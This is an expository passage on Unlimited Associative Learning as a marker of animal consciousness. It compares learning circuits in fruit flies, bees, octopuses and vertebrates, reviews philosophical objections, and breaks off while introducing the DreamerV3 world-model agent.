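Damage to the memory component therefore disrupted the value component's error signal, but the dopamine neurons still responded more to odours that predicted better rewards. Zhang and colleagues used computer models to explain the difference, and concluded that the hippocampus helps a rat infer which set of reward conditions currently applies. The predicted reward V, which has no clear location in the 2016 figure, seems to have had at least two sources in these rats, because the damage disrupted what they expected at the well but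 not the value of an odour.

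## The same functions in insect and octopus brains

Birch and colleagues conjecture that UAL evolved separately in vertebrates, in arthropods such as insects, and in cephalopods such as octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. If UAL requires the proposed architecture, all three groups should have its units and its two-way connections, however different their brains look. Researchers have mapped parts of insect and octopus learning circuits down to the synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to one another, so they can check the connections as well as the structures.

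Bronfman and colleagues matched the functions to these structures in their 2016 table:

| Function | Insects | Octopuses and other cephalopods |
|---|---|---|
| Combining sensory features | Mushroom body, central complex | Superior frontal lobe, vertical lobe, peduncle |
| Movement and body position | Central complex | Brain and peripheral nervous system |
| Value | Lateral accessory lobe, perhaps also mushroom body and central complex; dopamine and octopamine | Vertical lobe; octopamine and serotonin |
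| Memory for compounds | Mushroom body, central complex | Superior frontal lobe, vertical lobe |

The insect and octopus columns have the same weakness as the one for vertebrates. The central complex appears in every insect row, and "brain and peripheral nervous system" covers an octopus's entire nervous system, so that entry could hardly be wrong. The circuits are more informative than these columns.

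### The mushroom body and the central complex

In the fruit fly, learning about a smell in the mushroom bodies takes four steps:

1. An odour activates some of about 50 input channels, and projection neurons carry the resulting pattern to the mushroom body.
2. The projection neurons connect, largely at random, to about 2,000 Kenyon cells. Each Kenyon cell combines roughly six channels, and inhibition keeps all but about 5 per cent of the cells quiet.
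3. The Kenyon cells signal to a much smaller set of output neurons. Some of these promote approach and others promote avoidance.
4. If a reward or punishment arrives at about the same time, dopamine neurons change the connections between the active Kenyon cells and particular output neurons.

Learning usually weakens the connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons. *An optogenetic analogue of second-order reinforcement in Drosophila* (König, Khalili and colleagues, 2019) describes a dopamine neuron whose activation can substitute for punishment. Activating it while the fly smells an odour weakens the connection from the Kenyon cells to an output neuron that promotes approach, so the fly later avoids that odour.

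One problem in the numerical example was how an animal could have a unit ready for a pattern that no ancestor ever met. The random wiring helps with this because it gives a fly many arbitrary combinations from the start, and learning then assigns value to those that turn out to matter. If 100 of 2,000 Kenyon cells are active at a time, there are more than 10<sup>170</sup> possible sets of active cells, although many overlap too much for a fly to tell them apart.

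The mushroom body also receives visual input. *Discrimination Training with Multimodal Stimuli Changes Activity in the Mushroom Body* (2012) reports that, in recordings from hawkmoths, a colour could strengthen or weaken the response to an odour. The Kenyon cells are therefore a good match for the sensory integrating unit, and the dopamine neurons for the value unit. Insects also seem to learn from reward prediction error, since *The Mechanisms of Insect Cognition* (2019) reports that the Rescorla-Wagner theory applies to crickets.

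The memory and association units are harder to separate. A fly stores what it has learned in the connections between Kenyon cells and output neurons, which is also where sensory signals and dopamine arrive together. These connections fall into 16 compartments, each with its own dopamine and output neurons, so the fly has many small sites of association and memory, none obviously central.

The central complex lies on the midline of the insect brain. Some of its neurons track the direction the insect is facing, and its output helps steer the insect. It is the obvious candidate for the motor integrating unit, because an insect has to know its heading before it can choose a turn. But tracking direction is different from building a new sequence of movements and learning it as a whole. The heading signal is evidence for a body model of some kind, and only experiments on compound actions could show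 that the central complex performs the motor unit's other functions.

### Where the loops are in a fly's brain

Winding, Pedigo and colleagues (2023), in *The connectome of an insect brain*, mapped the brain of a fruit fly larva, which has 3,016 neurons and about 548,000 synapses. To find loops, they traced which neurons each cell could influence through chains of up to five connections. They then calculated what share of those neurons could send signals back to that cell.

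| Type of neuron | Role | Share that can signal back |
|---|---|---|
| Projection neurons | Carry sensory input | 1.2% |
| Kenyon cells | Combine sensory input | 0.1% |
| Convergence neurons | Combine learned and innate value | 42% |
| Output neurons | Signal learned value | 45% |
| Feedback neurons | Link output neurons to dopamine neurons | 51% |
| Dopamine neurons | Drive learning | 57% |

The loops are concentrated on the value side of the circuit, with very few on the sensory side. This fits poorly with the 2016 architecture, in which the sensory integrating unit sends predictions down to the primary sensory units. In the larva, features seem to combine mostly in one pass, which fits Barron and colleagues' argument that compound learning alone doesn't require two-way connections.

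The scores leave out some loops because they cover only connections from one neuron's axon, its output fibre, to another's dendrites, where most input arrives. These connections make up about two-thirds of the larva's synapses. Cervantes-Sandoval, Phan and colleagues (2017), in *Reciprocal synapses between mushroom body and dopamine neurons*, found two-way synapses between the axons of Kenyon cells and dopamine neurons in fruit flies. When they reduced the dopamine neurons' receptors for the Kenyon cells' signals, the flies learned less well. Lyutova, Selcho and colleagues (2019), in *Reward signaling in a recurrent circuit of dopaminergic neurons*, used light to activate the Kenyon cells of larvae during an odour, and this was enough to create a reward memory. Kenyon cells therefore take part in loops that run to the value system, not back to the senses.

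Some signals do travel back to the sensory side. Many of the neurons that carry commands out of the larva's brain also connect to neurons inside it, including projection neurons, most of them for taste. Winding and colleagues think these connections probably carry efference copies. All the dopamine neurons receive such signals, directly or indirectly, from neurons that run to the nerve cord. This is relevant to an odd feature of the 2016 figure, in which the unit that computes the reward error also receives an efference copy. The larva's wiring shows that an animal can bring the two kinds of information together, but not how it uses them.

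One loop has a known effect on behaviour. In a compartment called α1, the output neuron connects back to the dopamine neurons that modify its own inputs. *Behavioral Modulation by Spontaneous Activity of Dopamine Neurons* (2017) reports that blocking parts of this loop during training and shortly afterwards impaired long-term memory for a reward. *Reward signal in a recurrent circuit drives appetitive long-term memory formation* reports that blocking a different output neuron during training had no such effect, although flies need that neuron to recall the memory. So this loop helps a memory last, but that isn't evidence that a fly needs loops to perceive a compound.

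### An odour that acts as a reward

The 2016 figure left out second-order conditioning, but fruit flies now provide a detailed example of it. In *Hierarchical architecture of dopaminergic circuits enables second-order conditioning in Drosophila*, Yamada, Bushey and colleagues (2023) gave hungry flies an odour together with sugar for five minutes. A day later, they presented a new odour for 20 seconds followed by the first odour for 10 seconds, and a control odour by itself. After five of these rounds, all without sugar, the flies preferred the new odour to the control. The preference faded within a day, and two minutes of sugar training was not enough to produce it.

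To find out where the sugar memory had to be stored, Yamada and colleagues replaced the sugar with light that activated chosen dopamine neurons. A memory formed in the α1 compartment could still act as a reward a day later. They recorded from an output neuron in other compartments and found that its response to the new odour fell after a single round of second-order conditioning. They call α1 the "teacher" and the compartments that learn from it "students".

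A search of the adult fly's wiring map then led them to a neuron called SMP108, which has more connections to reward-related dopamine neurons than any other neuron of its chemical type. The proposed sequence is:

1. Sugar training weakens the α1 output neuron's response to the sugar odour.
2. This output neuron probably inhibits cells that excite SMP108, so SMP108 responds more strongly when the sugar odour returns.
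3. SMP108 excites dopamine neurons in the student compartments.
4. The dopamine changes the connections from Kenyon cells that the new odour has just activated.

Several experiments support this sequence. Pairing an odour with activation of reward-related dopamine neurons increased SMP108's response to that odour. Activating SMP108 released dopamine in several reward compartments but not in α1. Blocking SMP108's output with a toxin impaired second-order conditioning but not memory for the sugar odour. Yamada and colleagues couldn't restrict the block to the second stage of training, because the method required heat, and even flies with a working SMP108 failed the task at that temperature. The experiment therefore shows that flies need SMP108 for second-order conditioning, but not exactly when they need it.

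This is strong evidence that flies have the function, and it shows how they perform it. The circuit resembles the temporal-difference rule, in which the value of the next stimulus counts towards the error. But Yamada and colleagues describe the route from teacher to students as feedforward. It passes learned value from one part of the mushroom body to others and doesn't require a central unit that receives information from every system.

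The circuit may also be less flexible than UAL requires. Yamada and colleagues note that second-order learning in many animals seems to depend on how good the reinforcement was overall rather than on its particular features. If SMP108 passes on only that general value, a fly couldn't tell which food the new odour ultimately leads to. Researchers could test this by linking two new odours to two different foods and then making one food unpleasant. If the fly avoided only the odour linked to that food, it must have stored more than a general value.

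In *Minimal circuit motifs for second-order conditioning in the insect mushroom body*, Jürgensen, Schmitt and Nawrot (2024) simulated five circuits, each with 2,000 Kenyon cells, two output neurons and one dopamine neuron. In two of them, the trained odour activated the dopamine neuron through the Kenyon cells, and the other three used feedback from the output neurons. They searched 100 million combinations of settings for each circuit and found that all five could perform second-order conditioning, so an insect's ability to do it does not show which of these circuits it has. The circuit that performed best overall used adjustable connections from the Kenyon cells straight to the dopamine neuron, with no feedback from the output neurons.

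### A bee model that solves patterning

Peng and Chittka (2017), in *A Simple Computational Model of the Bee Mushroom Body*, make a similar point about compound stimuli. In a honeybee, 800 to 900 projection neurons send signals to 170,000 Kenyon cells, which in turn send signals to about 400 output neurons. The model uses 40 Kenyon cells for every projection neuron, gives each Kenyon cell 5 to 15 random inputs, and activates the 5 per cent of Kenyon cells with the strongest total input. It has two output neurons, one for reward and one for punishment.

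Reward strengthens the active connections onto the Kenyon cells and weakens the active connections from the Kenyon cells to the reward neuron. Punishment weakens the active connections both onto the Kenyon cells and from them to the punishment neuron. The model's preference for an odour depends on the difference between the two output neurons' responses, and a weaker response from the reward neuron counts as a stronger preference. Peng and Chittka based the design on anatomy and physiology where they could, and didn't tune it to reproduce particular behaviours.

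They first tested peak shift, an effect in which an animal responds most strongly to a stimulus it has never met. They made a series of artificial odours in which neighbours shared many active inputs, then rewarded odour 51 and punished odour 65. Averaged over 100 simulated bees, preference peaked slightly beyond odour 51, on the side away from odour 65. When the model learned only that odour 51 brought a reward, preference peaked at odour 51 itself. Real honeybees show the same pattern.

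The model also solved positive and negative patterning, in which the mixture of two odours has the opposite meaning from either odour alone. It did so after 20 trials, whether the odours shared 40 per cent of their inputs or none, and also with realistic patterns of activity. The Kenyon cells are essential for solving both tasks. *Olfactory learning without the mushroom bodies* describes a bee model without these cells that solved positive patterning but failed at negative patterning, as the earlier calculation predicts for a circuit that only adds its inputs.

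Peak shift and patterning depend on different features of the circuit. When Peng and Chittka fixed the connections onto the Kenyon cells, peak shift disappeared but patterning became slightly better. Giving each Kenyon cell more inputs made peak shift more likely and patterning less likely. If the connections are fixed in real bees, the model's explanation of peak shift fails, though its explanation of patterning still holds. Peng and Chittka cite evidence that a reward pathway reaches these connections in bees, but the standard account in *Reinforcement learning as a robotics-inspired framework for insect navigation* (2024) treats them as fixed.

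The model leaves out most of the UAL list:

- **Time:** each odour is a single fixed pattern, so the model can't learn across a gap or recognise an order of events.
- **Second-order conditioning:** reward always comes from outside, so a learned odour can't act as one.
- **Value:** hunger has no effect, and the learning rule has no term for expected reward, so the model has no way to produce blocking.
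- **Action:** the output is a preference, and the model doesn't choose or combine movements.

Peng and Chittka's model shows that one layer of random combinations is enough for some learning about compounds. They conclude that forms of learning that look more advanced than simple association need not require more complex computation. Their circuit includes a loop, because inhibitory feedback keeps the Kenyon cells sparsely active, and they cite experiments in which bees needed such feedback for patterning. But this feedback only limits how many cells respond and doesn't carry a prediction of which features will appear.

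### The octopus's vertical lobe

The vertical lobe is near the top of an octopus's brain and contains about 25 million neurons, roughly half of those in the central nervous system. Visual information reaches it from the superior frontal lobe through 1.8 million axons. These connect to small neurons called amacrine cells, which connect to about 65,000 large neurons. The axons of the large neurons are the lobe's only output. As in the mushroom body, the signals spread across many small cells and then converge on far fewer.

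Octopuses use this system to learn. *Cell type diversity in a developing octopus brain* (2022) notes that removing the vertical lobe impairs memory formation. Strongly stimulating the incoming axons causes long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in synaptic strength, at their connections with the amacrine cells. Octopuses can learn to avoid a target in about ten trials, and they need both these axons and the lobe's capacity for potentiation to do so.

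But Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular and synaptic organization of the Octopus vertical lobe*, note that researchers believe long-term storage occurs outside the vertical lobe. If so, the lobe helps an octopus acquire memories but isn't the whole memory unit. The damage experiments can't settle this alone, because removing either a place where memories form or a place that stores them could leave an octopus unable to learn something new.

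Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues (2023), in *Connectomics of the Octopus vulgaris vertical lobe*, used 892 thin slices from one octopus to map a block containing less than a ten-thousandth of the lobe's volume. They traced 516 pieces of cells and found seven cell types that take part in the circuit.

| Cell type | Main input | Likely role |
|---|---|---|
| Superior frontal axons | From outside the lobe | Carry processed visual features |
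| Simple amacrine cells (89.3% of the lobe's cells) | One superior frontal axon each | Pass on one feature, with a strength that learning can change |
| Complex amacrine cells (1.6%) | Dozens to hundreds of axons and simple amacrine cells | Track overall activity and inhibit the output |
| Large neurons | Both kinds of amacrine cell | Carry the lobe's output |
| Input fibres to the complex cells | From outside the lobe | Perhaps carry pain signals |
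| Ascending fibres | Probably from outside the lobe, with strong input from simple amacrine cells | Release serotonin or other modulators |
| Other modulatory fibres | Unknown | Release modulators over wide areas |

Unlike a Kenyon cell, which combines several inputs and so can respond to a conjunction, a simple amacrine cell receives one input and responds in proportion to it. Bidel and colleagues propose that several hundred simple cells and a few complex ones form an "association module" that does what a single combining neuron does in other animals. They based this on how closely the cells' fibres run together, and haven't recorded a module responding to a compound stimulus.

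The complex amacrine cells could provide the missing conjunctions. The 2025 paper suggests that they combine many inputs and fire once the total is high enough. A complex cell that fired only when two features appeared together, and then inhibited the output, would act like the negatively weighted conjunction unit in the earlier negative patterning example. The wiring allows this, but only recordings from living cells could show that it happens.

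### Is the octopus circuit re-entrant?

Bidel and colleagues found that, in the part they mapped, fast signals travel in one direction, from the incoming axons through the amacrine cells to the large neurons. The real circuit had significantly fewer feedback loops than versions in which they had randomised the direction of the connections. The only direct loops were four two-way contacts, all between ascending fibres.

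The vertical lobe's mostly one-way wiring is evidence against the architecture if the architecture requires two-way connections inside every unit. If it requires them only between units, as the 2021 diagram shows, the lobe could be part of a larger loop. Bidel and colleagues' results suggest two places where such loops might exist.

One is between the simple amacrine cells and the ascending fibres. The simple cells make many synapses on these fibres, which may respond by releasing serotonin that spreads back to the cells without crossing a synapse. A wiring map can't show this serotonin signal. The signal could help the octopus strengthen whichever connections had just been active, but it is diffuse and so poorly suited to carrying a detailed prediction about a shape or colour.

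A longer loop might run through the subvertical lobe, which receives the vertical lobe's output. Bidel and colleagues suggest that the input fibres to the complex amacrine cells come from there and adjust the output to suit its target. They haven't traced these fibres to their source, and a block 27 micrometres thick couldn't contain such a long route. The lack of loops in the sample is therefore good evidence about the vertical lobe's local circuits but weak evidence about the octopus's whole brain.

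An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by blocking the return route from the subvertical lobe while leaving the path through the vertical lobe intact. If the octopus could still learn simple features but not new compounds, compound learning would need the larger loop. If it learned both normally, the one-way path would be enough.

### What the three brains have in common

The comparison with vertebrates shows more agreement about functions than about how brains organise them.

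| | Vertebrates | Fruit flies and bees | Octopuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining features | Several regions, with signals in both directions | Kenyon cells, mostly in one direction | Perhaps groups of amacrine cells, in one direction within the vertical lobe |
| Changes during learning | Hippocampus and other regions | Connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons | Connections onto simple amacrine cells |
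| Signals about value | Dopamine, among others | Dopamine and octopamine | Probably serotonin, octopamine and dopamine |
| Known or possible loops | Within the hippocampus, and between it and the cortex | Mainly between output neurons and dopamine neurons | Possibly through modulatory fibres or the subvertical lobe |

In all three, a large population of cells represents what the animal senses, and chemical signals about value influence which connections change. But such signals also occur in animals that the UAL theorists count as limited learners, so their presence isn't enough to identify the UAL architecture. Bidel and colleagues, for example, compare serotonin's role in the octopus with its role in the sea slug *Aplysia*, where it strengthens the connections behind a defensive reflex. The large layer of small cells is a better candidate for what sets these animals apart, but a single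 layer isn't a hierarchy that makes predictions.

Similar solutions in separate lineages would be evidence that UAL needs them only if the lineages evolved them independently. The last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago, but *Cell type diversity in a developing octopus brain* reports that gene activity in vertical lobe cells resembles that in one class of fly Kenyon cells, and mentions a proposal that mushroom body-like structures in several animal groups have a common origin. Bronfman and colleagues themselves describe the insect mushroom body and central complex as probably homologous to the vertebrate hippocampus and basal ganglia, meaning that they descend from the same ancestral structures. UAL could still have evolved three times from inherited parts, but shared ancestry would then explain their resemblance, whether or not UAL requires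 them.

It is also uncertain whether insects have the full ability. Birch and colleagues point out that bees and flies have learned about compound stimuli using sight but shown second-order conditioning using smell, so the two might depend on separate mechanisms that both fall short of UAL. Experiments with smells are weak evidence of learning across a time gap, because traces of an odour may linger after the experimenter has removed it.

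Fruit flies are the best animals for testing function and organisation together, because researchers can silence a chosen type of neuron. They would first have to show that a fly can learn about one new visual compound across a time gap and then use it to learn about another. If blocking feedback to the dopamine neurons stopped the second stage but not the first, this would show only that learned value needs a route back to the value system. The stronger claim is that compound learning itself depends on signals returning to the sensory side. If that is right, blocking those signals should stop the first stage as well.

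## Do the parts form one system, and is any part missing?

Giving the same fly all of these tests would also bear on a claim behind the definition of UAL. Birch and colleagues hold that its five features form a "natural cluster", meaning that they share some mechanisms and so tend to occur together. The architecture depends on something like this, because if each feature had its own mechanism, an animal could have all five without a central association unit.

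### Why the abilities might belong together

Birch and colleagues argue that completing a familiar pattern overlaps with second-order conditioning, that comparing two patterns needs the same kind of memory as trace conditioning, and that an animal has to revise what it has learned when its surroundings change.

The last step differs from the others because it relies only on the other abilities being of little use without revaluation, not on their sharing a mechanism with it. Similarly, grazing mammals need both grinding teeth and long guts, so the two evolved together, but breaking a tooth doesn't damage the gut.

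The earlier steps also have gaps. The fruit fly's circuit for second-order conditioning passes on learned value and doesn't seem to need pattern completion. Remembering one pattern while looking at another may take only a second or two, whereas trace conditioning can involve much longer delays.

*How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?* (Saberi, 2025) uses the philosopher Richard Boyd's standard for when a set of properties forms a natural kind. Either some of the properties must make the others more likely, or an underlying mechanism must keep them together, and the grouping must also support useful generalisations. Saberi applies this standard to major evolutionary transitions, but it can also be applied to the five abilities. They could meet it simply because natural selection favours them in the same animals, even if they don't share an architecture.

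### Three predictions

Birch and colleagues derive three predictions from the claim: the abilities should develop together, evolve together and fail together.

The first is that developing one ability helps or enables others to develop. The order in which the abilities develop could differ between vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods. The 2020 paper gives no developmental data.

The second prediction is that the abilities tend to evolve together. Suppose that 40 out of 100 animal lineages can learn across a time gap and 30 can do second-order conditioning. If the abilities were independent, about 12 would have both. The theory predicts clearly more than 12, although some lineages may have one ability without the other. The pond snail *Lymnaea stagnalis* may be an example. It has shown second-order conditioning with simple tastes, but it belongs to a group that the UAL theorists tentatively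 count as limited learners, and Birch and colleagues knew of no experiments on whether it can discriminate compounds.

Testing this prediction would take a lot of data. If all vertebrates inherited the five abilities from one ancestor, a thousand vertebrate species would count as only one independent case. Researchers also test rats and honeybees far more often than most animals, so these species would have positive results for many abilities even if the abilities were unrelated.

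The third prediction is that brain damage that impairs one ability also impairs the others to some extent, though it may spare limited learning. The hippocampal results only partly fit this prediction, since lesions impair trace conditioning but made rats better at learning an action with a delayed reward. The abilities in the cluster are also harder than simple conditioning, so any serious injury might impair all of them. Researchers could control for this with a difficult task from outside the cluster, such as telling two very similar tones apart.

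Since 2020, researchers have learned more about the individual abilities. *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness* (Gottlieb, 2024) describes a 2022 study by Grover and colleagues in which fruit flies learned about visual stimuli across gaps of up to 20 seconds. Using visual stimuli avoids the problem of lingering odours. Yamada and colleagues worked out the fly's circuit for second-order conditioning, but they used odours. Neither study gave all five tests to the same animals, so the claim that the abilities form a cluster is still a conjecture.

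### The objections and their targets

Most of the criticism concerns the other list, the eight capacities that UAL is meant to require. *Biology & Philosophy* published nine commentaries on the 2020 paper, and Birch and colleagues replied in 2021. The table lists the main objections, including a later one from Gottlieb, and what depends on each.

| Objection | Does it affect the architecture? | Does it affect the link to consciousness? |
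|---|---|---|
| The capacities are unrelated | Yes | Yes |
| A higher-order representation is missing | No | Yes |
| Attention explains the learning | Yes | Yes |
| A spatial point of view is missing | Yes | Yes |
| Sorting events in real time matters more than learning | Mainly the account of why it evolved | Only indirectly |
| Internal maps should be a requirement | Yes, if UAL needs them | Yes, because animals without them would not count as conscious |
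| Nobody has said how simple each part can be | Yes | Yes |
| Few theories accept UAL as evidence | No | Yes |

### Unrelated features and a missing ingredient

In *The Extra Ingredient*, Brown, LeDoux and Rosenthal object that the eight features "have almost nothing to do with one another" and seem to come from various popular theories. They also argue that the features can occur without consciousness. For example, the cerebellum integrates movement signals over time, receptors for tissue damage already give a stimulus a negative value, and an immune response distinguishes self from other. Brown and colleagues accept that the features might produce consciousness only in combination, but see no reason to believe this.

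The simplified diagram of 2021 was part of the reply to the charge that the features of unlimited associative learning are unrelated. Birch and colleagues point out that Gánti's list of the features of life also looks miscellaneous until one sees the chemoton. This is a good answer, because in the diagram the value of a ball can influence the animal's memory of it and its next movement, whereas an immune response and a damage receptor belong to separate systems. Gottlieb also finds more unity in their list than the critics do, because attention helps information reach the workspace, which integrates it.

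But a diagram can only show how the capacities might fit together. Halina, Harrison and Klein argue in *Evolutionary Transition Markers and the Origins of Consciousness* that the UAL framework can't distinguish "clusters" from "clutters" of properties sufficient for consciousness unless it commits to a theory of the mechanisms involved. The diagram is a step toward such a theory, but it gives little detail about the mechanisms.

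Brown and colleagues also think the list lacks the one thing that matters, a person's awareness of their own mental state. People who perceive something subliminally are unaware of perceiving it and sincerely deny that they did. Brown and colleagues conclude from this that people must be aware, in some suitable way, of every conscious state they have. As stated, this doesn't follow, because people could be unaware of all their unconscious states and of some conscious ones too. A higher-order theorist can answer that a conscious state of which someone is wholly unaware makes no sense, but the two sides disagree about exactly that.

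Birch and colleagues reply with a dilemma. Suppose someone sees a blue sky but thinks they are seeing a red one. If the experience is blue, the thought seems to contribute nothing. If it is red, thoughts determine what people experience, which is hard to believe because people can see about a million colours but have concepts for only a tiny fraction.

They are more sympathetic to a version by the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, in which the brain merely marks some perceptions as reliable. This marking could be part of how the architecture combines sensory and motor information, and Bronfman and colleagues had already proposed weighting errors by their reliability.

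This dispute doesn't affect what an animal needs in order to learn that a ball means food. If higher-order theorists are right, an animal could have the whole architecture and pass every test of UAL without experiencing anything.

### Is attention enough?

In *Attention explains the transition to unlimited associative learning better than consciousness*, Montemayor (2021) argues that attention explains UAL and that all the relevant kinds of attention can occur without experience. UAL would then show only that an animal can use information to act and make decisions, which philosophers call access consciousness. Montemayor thinks attention skills for navigating and hunting explain the evolution of UAL better than experience does.

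Attention is important for trace conditioning. Gottlieb describes experiments by Clark, Squire and colleagues in which people heard a tone and, after it stopped, felt a puff of air in the eye. Only people who noticed the relation between the tone and the puff learned to blink at the tone, and watching a film interfered with learning. In a later experiment, people who tried to predict the puff learned to blink at the tone, but people who tried to predict their own blinks did not.

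These results show that trace conditioning depends on attention, but not that attention is enough for UAL. Birch and colleagues reply that discriminating new compounds is a perceptual ability that attention alone doesn't provide. The negative patterning problem supports their reply, because an animal could attend fully to both stimuli and still fail if it had nothing that represented the pair.

It is still unclear whether all this learning could happen unconsciously, and the evidence on single abilities is mixed. Brown and colleagues cite reports of instrumental conditioning with subliminal stimuli and of brain responses during trace conditioning without awareness. Gottlieb mentions a study in which people learned across a time gap while asleep. Birch describes a study by Scott and colleagues in which people seemed to link spoken names with pictures of professions when both were subliminal.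 But Birch and colleagues cite studies in which trace conditioning, instrumental conditioning and reversal learning all seemed to require awareness. They also say they have seen no evidence of anyone performing the whole UAL package unconsciously.

This last reply is hard to reconcile with the natural-cluster claim. If the five abilities share most of their mechanisms, unconscious trace conditioning would suggest that many of those mechanisms can work without experience. If the abilities share very few, unconscious trace conditioning would be little evidence about the others, but the five would hardly form a cluster. The UAL theorists could answer that consciousness depends on the units working together, and that a single ability doesn't require them to. In that case, tests of single abilities in animals are also weak evidence of consciousness.

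### A body in space

In *Assessing unlimited associative learning as a transition marker*, Irvine (2021) argues that the eight capacities fall into two groups. The first includes binding, broadcast with attention, integration over time and evaluation, and UAL is partly a restatement of these. For instance, learning about compounds tests for binding, and trace conditioning tests for integration over time.

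This makes part of the architecture claim less informative than it looks, because we would already expect an animal that learns from reward to have some way of evaluating things. For this group, the architecture adds a proposal about how the units are connected, so evidence about those connections matters more than a list of brain regions for each capacity.

The second group includes representation of the world and the body, agency, embodiment and the distinction between self and other. According to Irvine, together these mean that an animal represents its own body in space, from its own point of view, while it chooses actions to reach a goal. Irvine doubts that associative learning is a good test for this and suggests a second transition marker. Other researchers, including the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker, have argued that this group alone is enough for consciousness.

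In another commentary, David Rudrauf and Kenneth Williford propose adding three-dimensional projective geometry, the capacity to represent space as it appears from a particular viewpoint. Birch and colleagues find this too focused on vision, because an animal without a three-dimensional representation of space might still consciously experience smells and touches. They think a broader notion of a point of view is close to the distinction between self-caused and other events, which UAL already requires.

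The reply is reasonable about vision, but it doesn't fully answer Irvine. An animal held still and given odours and sugar could learn about compounds, build chains of associations, bridge gaps in time and revise values without knowing where its body was. Passing these tests would therefore be weak evidence for the body model in the 2016 circuit. Learning new sequences of its own movements would be better evidence.

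The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith places more weight on what an active animal does in the moment than on learning. When a fish swims through weeds, it has to distinguish the sensations caused by its own movements from those caused by something else, whether or not it learns from them. UAL might then be a good marker of consciousness without having been very important in evolution. Birch and colleagues accept that real-time control may have done more than learning to drive the Cambrian explosion, the rapid diversification of animals that began about 540 million years ago. They also say that animals can use the same capacities for other purposes, and that binding and selective attention may develop before an individual can perform UAL.

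If real-time control came first, the sensory, motor and value units could have started working together before animals had a dedicated memory for compounds. UAL might still require the whole architecture, but it wouldn't explain why most of the architecture evolved. That would weaken Zacks and Jablonka's claim that the benefits of UAL drove the evolution of the workspace.

The biologist Jon Mallatt proposed ruling out consciousness in animals without internal maps, which are representations whose structure matches that of what they represent. Birch and colleagues rejected the proposal but agree that maps are extremely important. Requiring maps would make the architecture more specific. It would also raise the question of whether insects have them, because Kenyon cells combine odour channels largely at random, which doesn't look like a map. The central complex, which tracks the insect's heading,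 is a better candidate.

### How many theories would accept the evidence?

Birch has suggested looking for signs of consciousness that researchers can accept whichever theory they prefer. Gottlieb argues that UAL isn't such a sign, using trace conditioning as the main example. To learn across a gap between two stimuli, an animal has to attend to the first and keep it in working memory, which Gottlieb equates with having it in the global workspace. The question is then whether access to the workspace is evidence of consciousness.

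For Gottlieb, evidence must both make a claim probable and have an explanatory connection to it. If a man takes his wife's contraceptive pills, it is almost certain that he won't get pregnant, but his taking them isn't evidence of this because it doesn't explain why he won't. Gottlieb says that on most theories, access and consciousness don't have the required connection.

| Theory | What it focuses on | Is access evidence of consciousness, according to Gottlieb? |
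|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Entry into the workspace | Yes |
| Jesse Prinz's attention theory | Attention that makes a perception available to working memory | Yes |
| Lau's reality monitoring | A mechanism that marks perceptions as reliable | Plausibly |
| Recurrent processing | Signals returning from higher to lower sensory areas | No |
| Higher-order thought | Awareness of one's own mental state | No |
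| Integrated information | How far a system's information forms a unified whole | Doubtful |
| Attention schema | The brain's model of its own attention | No |
| Midbrain theory | A model of the animal in space | No |

The argument depends on reducing the eight capacities to access, which leaves out features that matter to other theories. In 2021, Birch and colleagues argued that recurrent processing theorists should find the architecture more than sufficient, because those theorists think integrated perceptual processing is enough for experience. On that theory, an animal would be conscious because of the loops in its sensory unit, and UAL would be evidence of consciousness if it required such loops. The evidence from fly larvae casts doubt on this requirement, since the larvae have very few loops on the sensory side. The number of theories that support UAL as a marker of consciousness therefore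 depends partly on which connections UAL needs.

Gottlieb also relies on the natural-cluster claim to extend the conclusion from trace conditioning to the rest of UAL. If the abilities don't share mechanisms, each one needs a separate argument. Gottlieb does allow that a marker credible on only two theories may still justify precautions about how people treat animals.

### How simple can each part be?

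Birch and colleagues quote Masciari and Carruthers as saying that even if everyone agreed that the eight capacities are enough for consciousness in humans, there would be no agreement about how "pared down" each one could become and still be enough. This problem affects both the architecture and its link to consciousness.

Birch and colleagues answer with their argument about removing language and other dispensable abilities from human consciousness. That argument leaves the remaining abilities at human capacity, so it doesn't show what would happen if memory held only two patterns or the workspace received only three signals.

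The minimum matters to their argument that the architecture is sufficient for experience. They say the architecture implies at least a minimal form of every capacity on the list, so if the list "understood minimally" is enough for experience, the architecture is too. A very small nervous system could have all of these minimal capacities, as in the table's imaginary animal with about ten neurons.

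| Capacity | Version in the small animal |
|---|---|
| Global accessibility and broadcast | A central neuron receives signals from the other parts and sends its output back to them |
| Binding and differentiation | One neuron fires only when light and vibration occur together, while separate neurons still signal each |
| Selective attention and exclusion | The central neuron strengthens one sensory signal and weakens the other |
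| Intentionality | One neuron tracks the light outside and another tracks how far the body is bent |
| Integration over time | Sensory signals fade over several seconds |
| An evaluative system | A neuron responds to food, and more strongly when the gut is empty |
| Agency and embodiment | The animal turns left or right, depending on which turn has led to food |
| Self/other registration | A copy of the command to turn cancels the change in light that the turn causes |

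These neurons are living cells, so restricting the sufficiency claim to living organisms doesn't exclude the animal. Yet few people would be confident that it has experiences. If the UAL theorists want to exclude it, they need a stricter account of at least one capacity.

Their best reply is that UAL itself sets the minimum. The small animal has a unit for only one compound, so it can't learn in an open-ended way. This gives a useful standard for binding and memory, because an animal with UAL must be able to learn far more patterns than it will ever meet. The standard is less helpful for the other capacities, because more sensory and memory neurons might let the animal learn about billions of possible patterns while its attention and self/other registration stayed almost as simple as before.

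Birch and colleagues ask whether researchers can build models that are minimally sufficient for UAL. To find one, researchers could start with a network that passes all the tests with the same new compound, then simplify one part at a time until it fails. This could show how much broadcast or self/other registration the learning needs, and whether it could do without any of the parts. The results would give "some basic form" a measurable meaning for the architecture claim. The minimum for consciousness might still be higher, and it might not be an exact point, since Birch and colleagues suspect that the transition to consciousness was gradual.

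## Reinforcement-learning agents that learn a model of their world

A researcher who wants a network that passes all the tests can start with existing world-model agents. The small program at the end of the numerical example worked only because its designer had chosen which features belonged together. World-model agents learn these groupings from experience. They learn to predict what they will sense next and what reward will follow, then train in situations simulated from those predictions.

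DreamerV3 is a well-documented example. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues present it as the third generation of their design in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025). *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still treats it as representative of the approach.

### How DreamerV3 works

At every time step, the agent takes in an input x, such as a camera picture, and its networks do the following:

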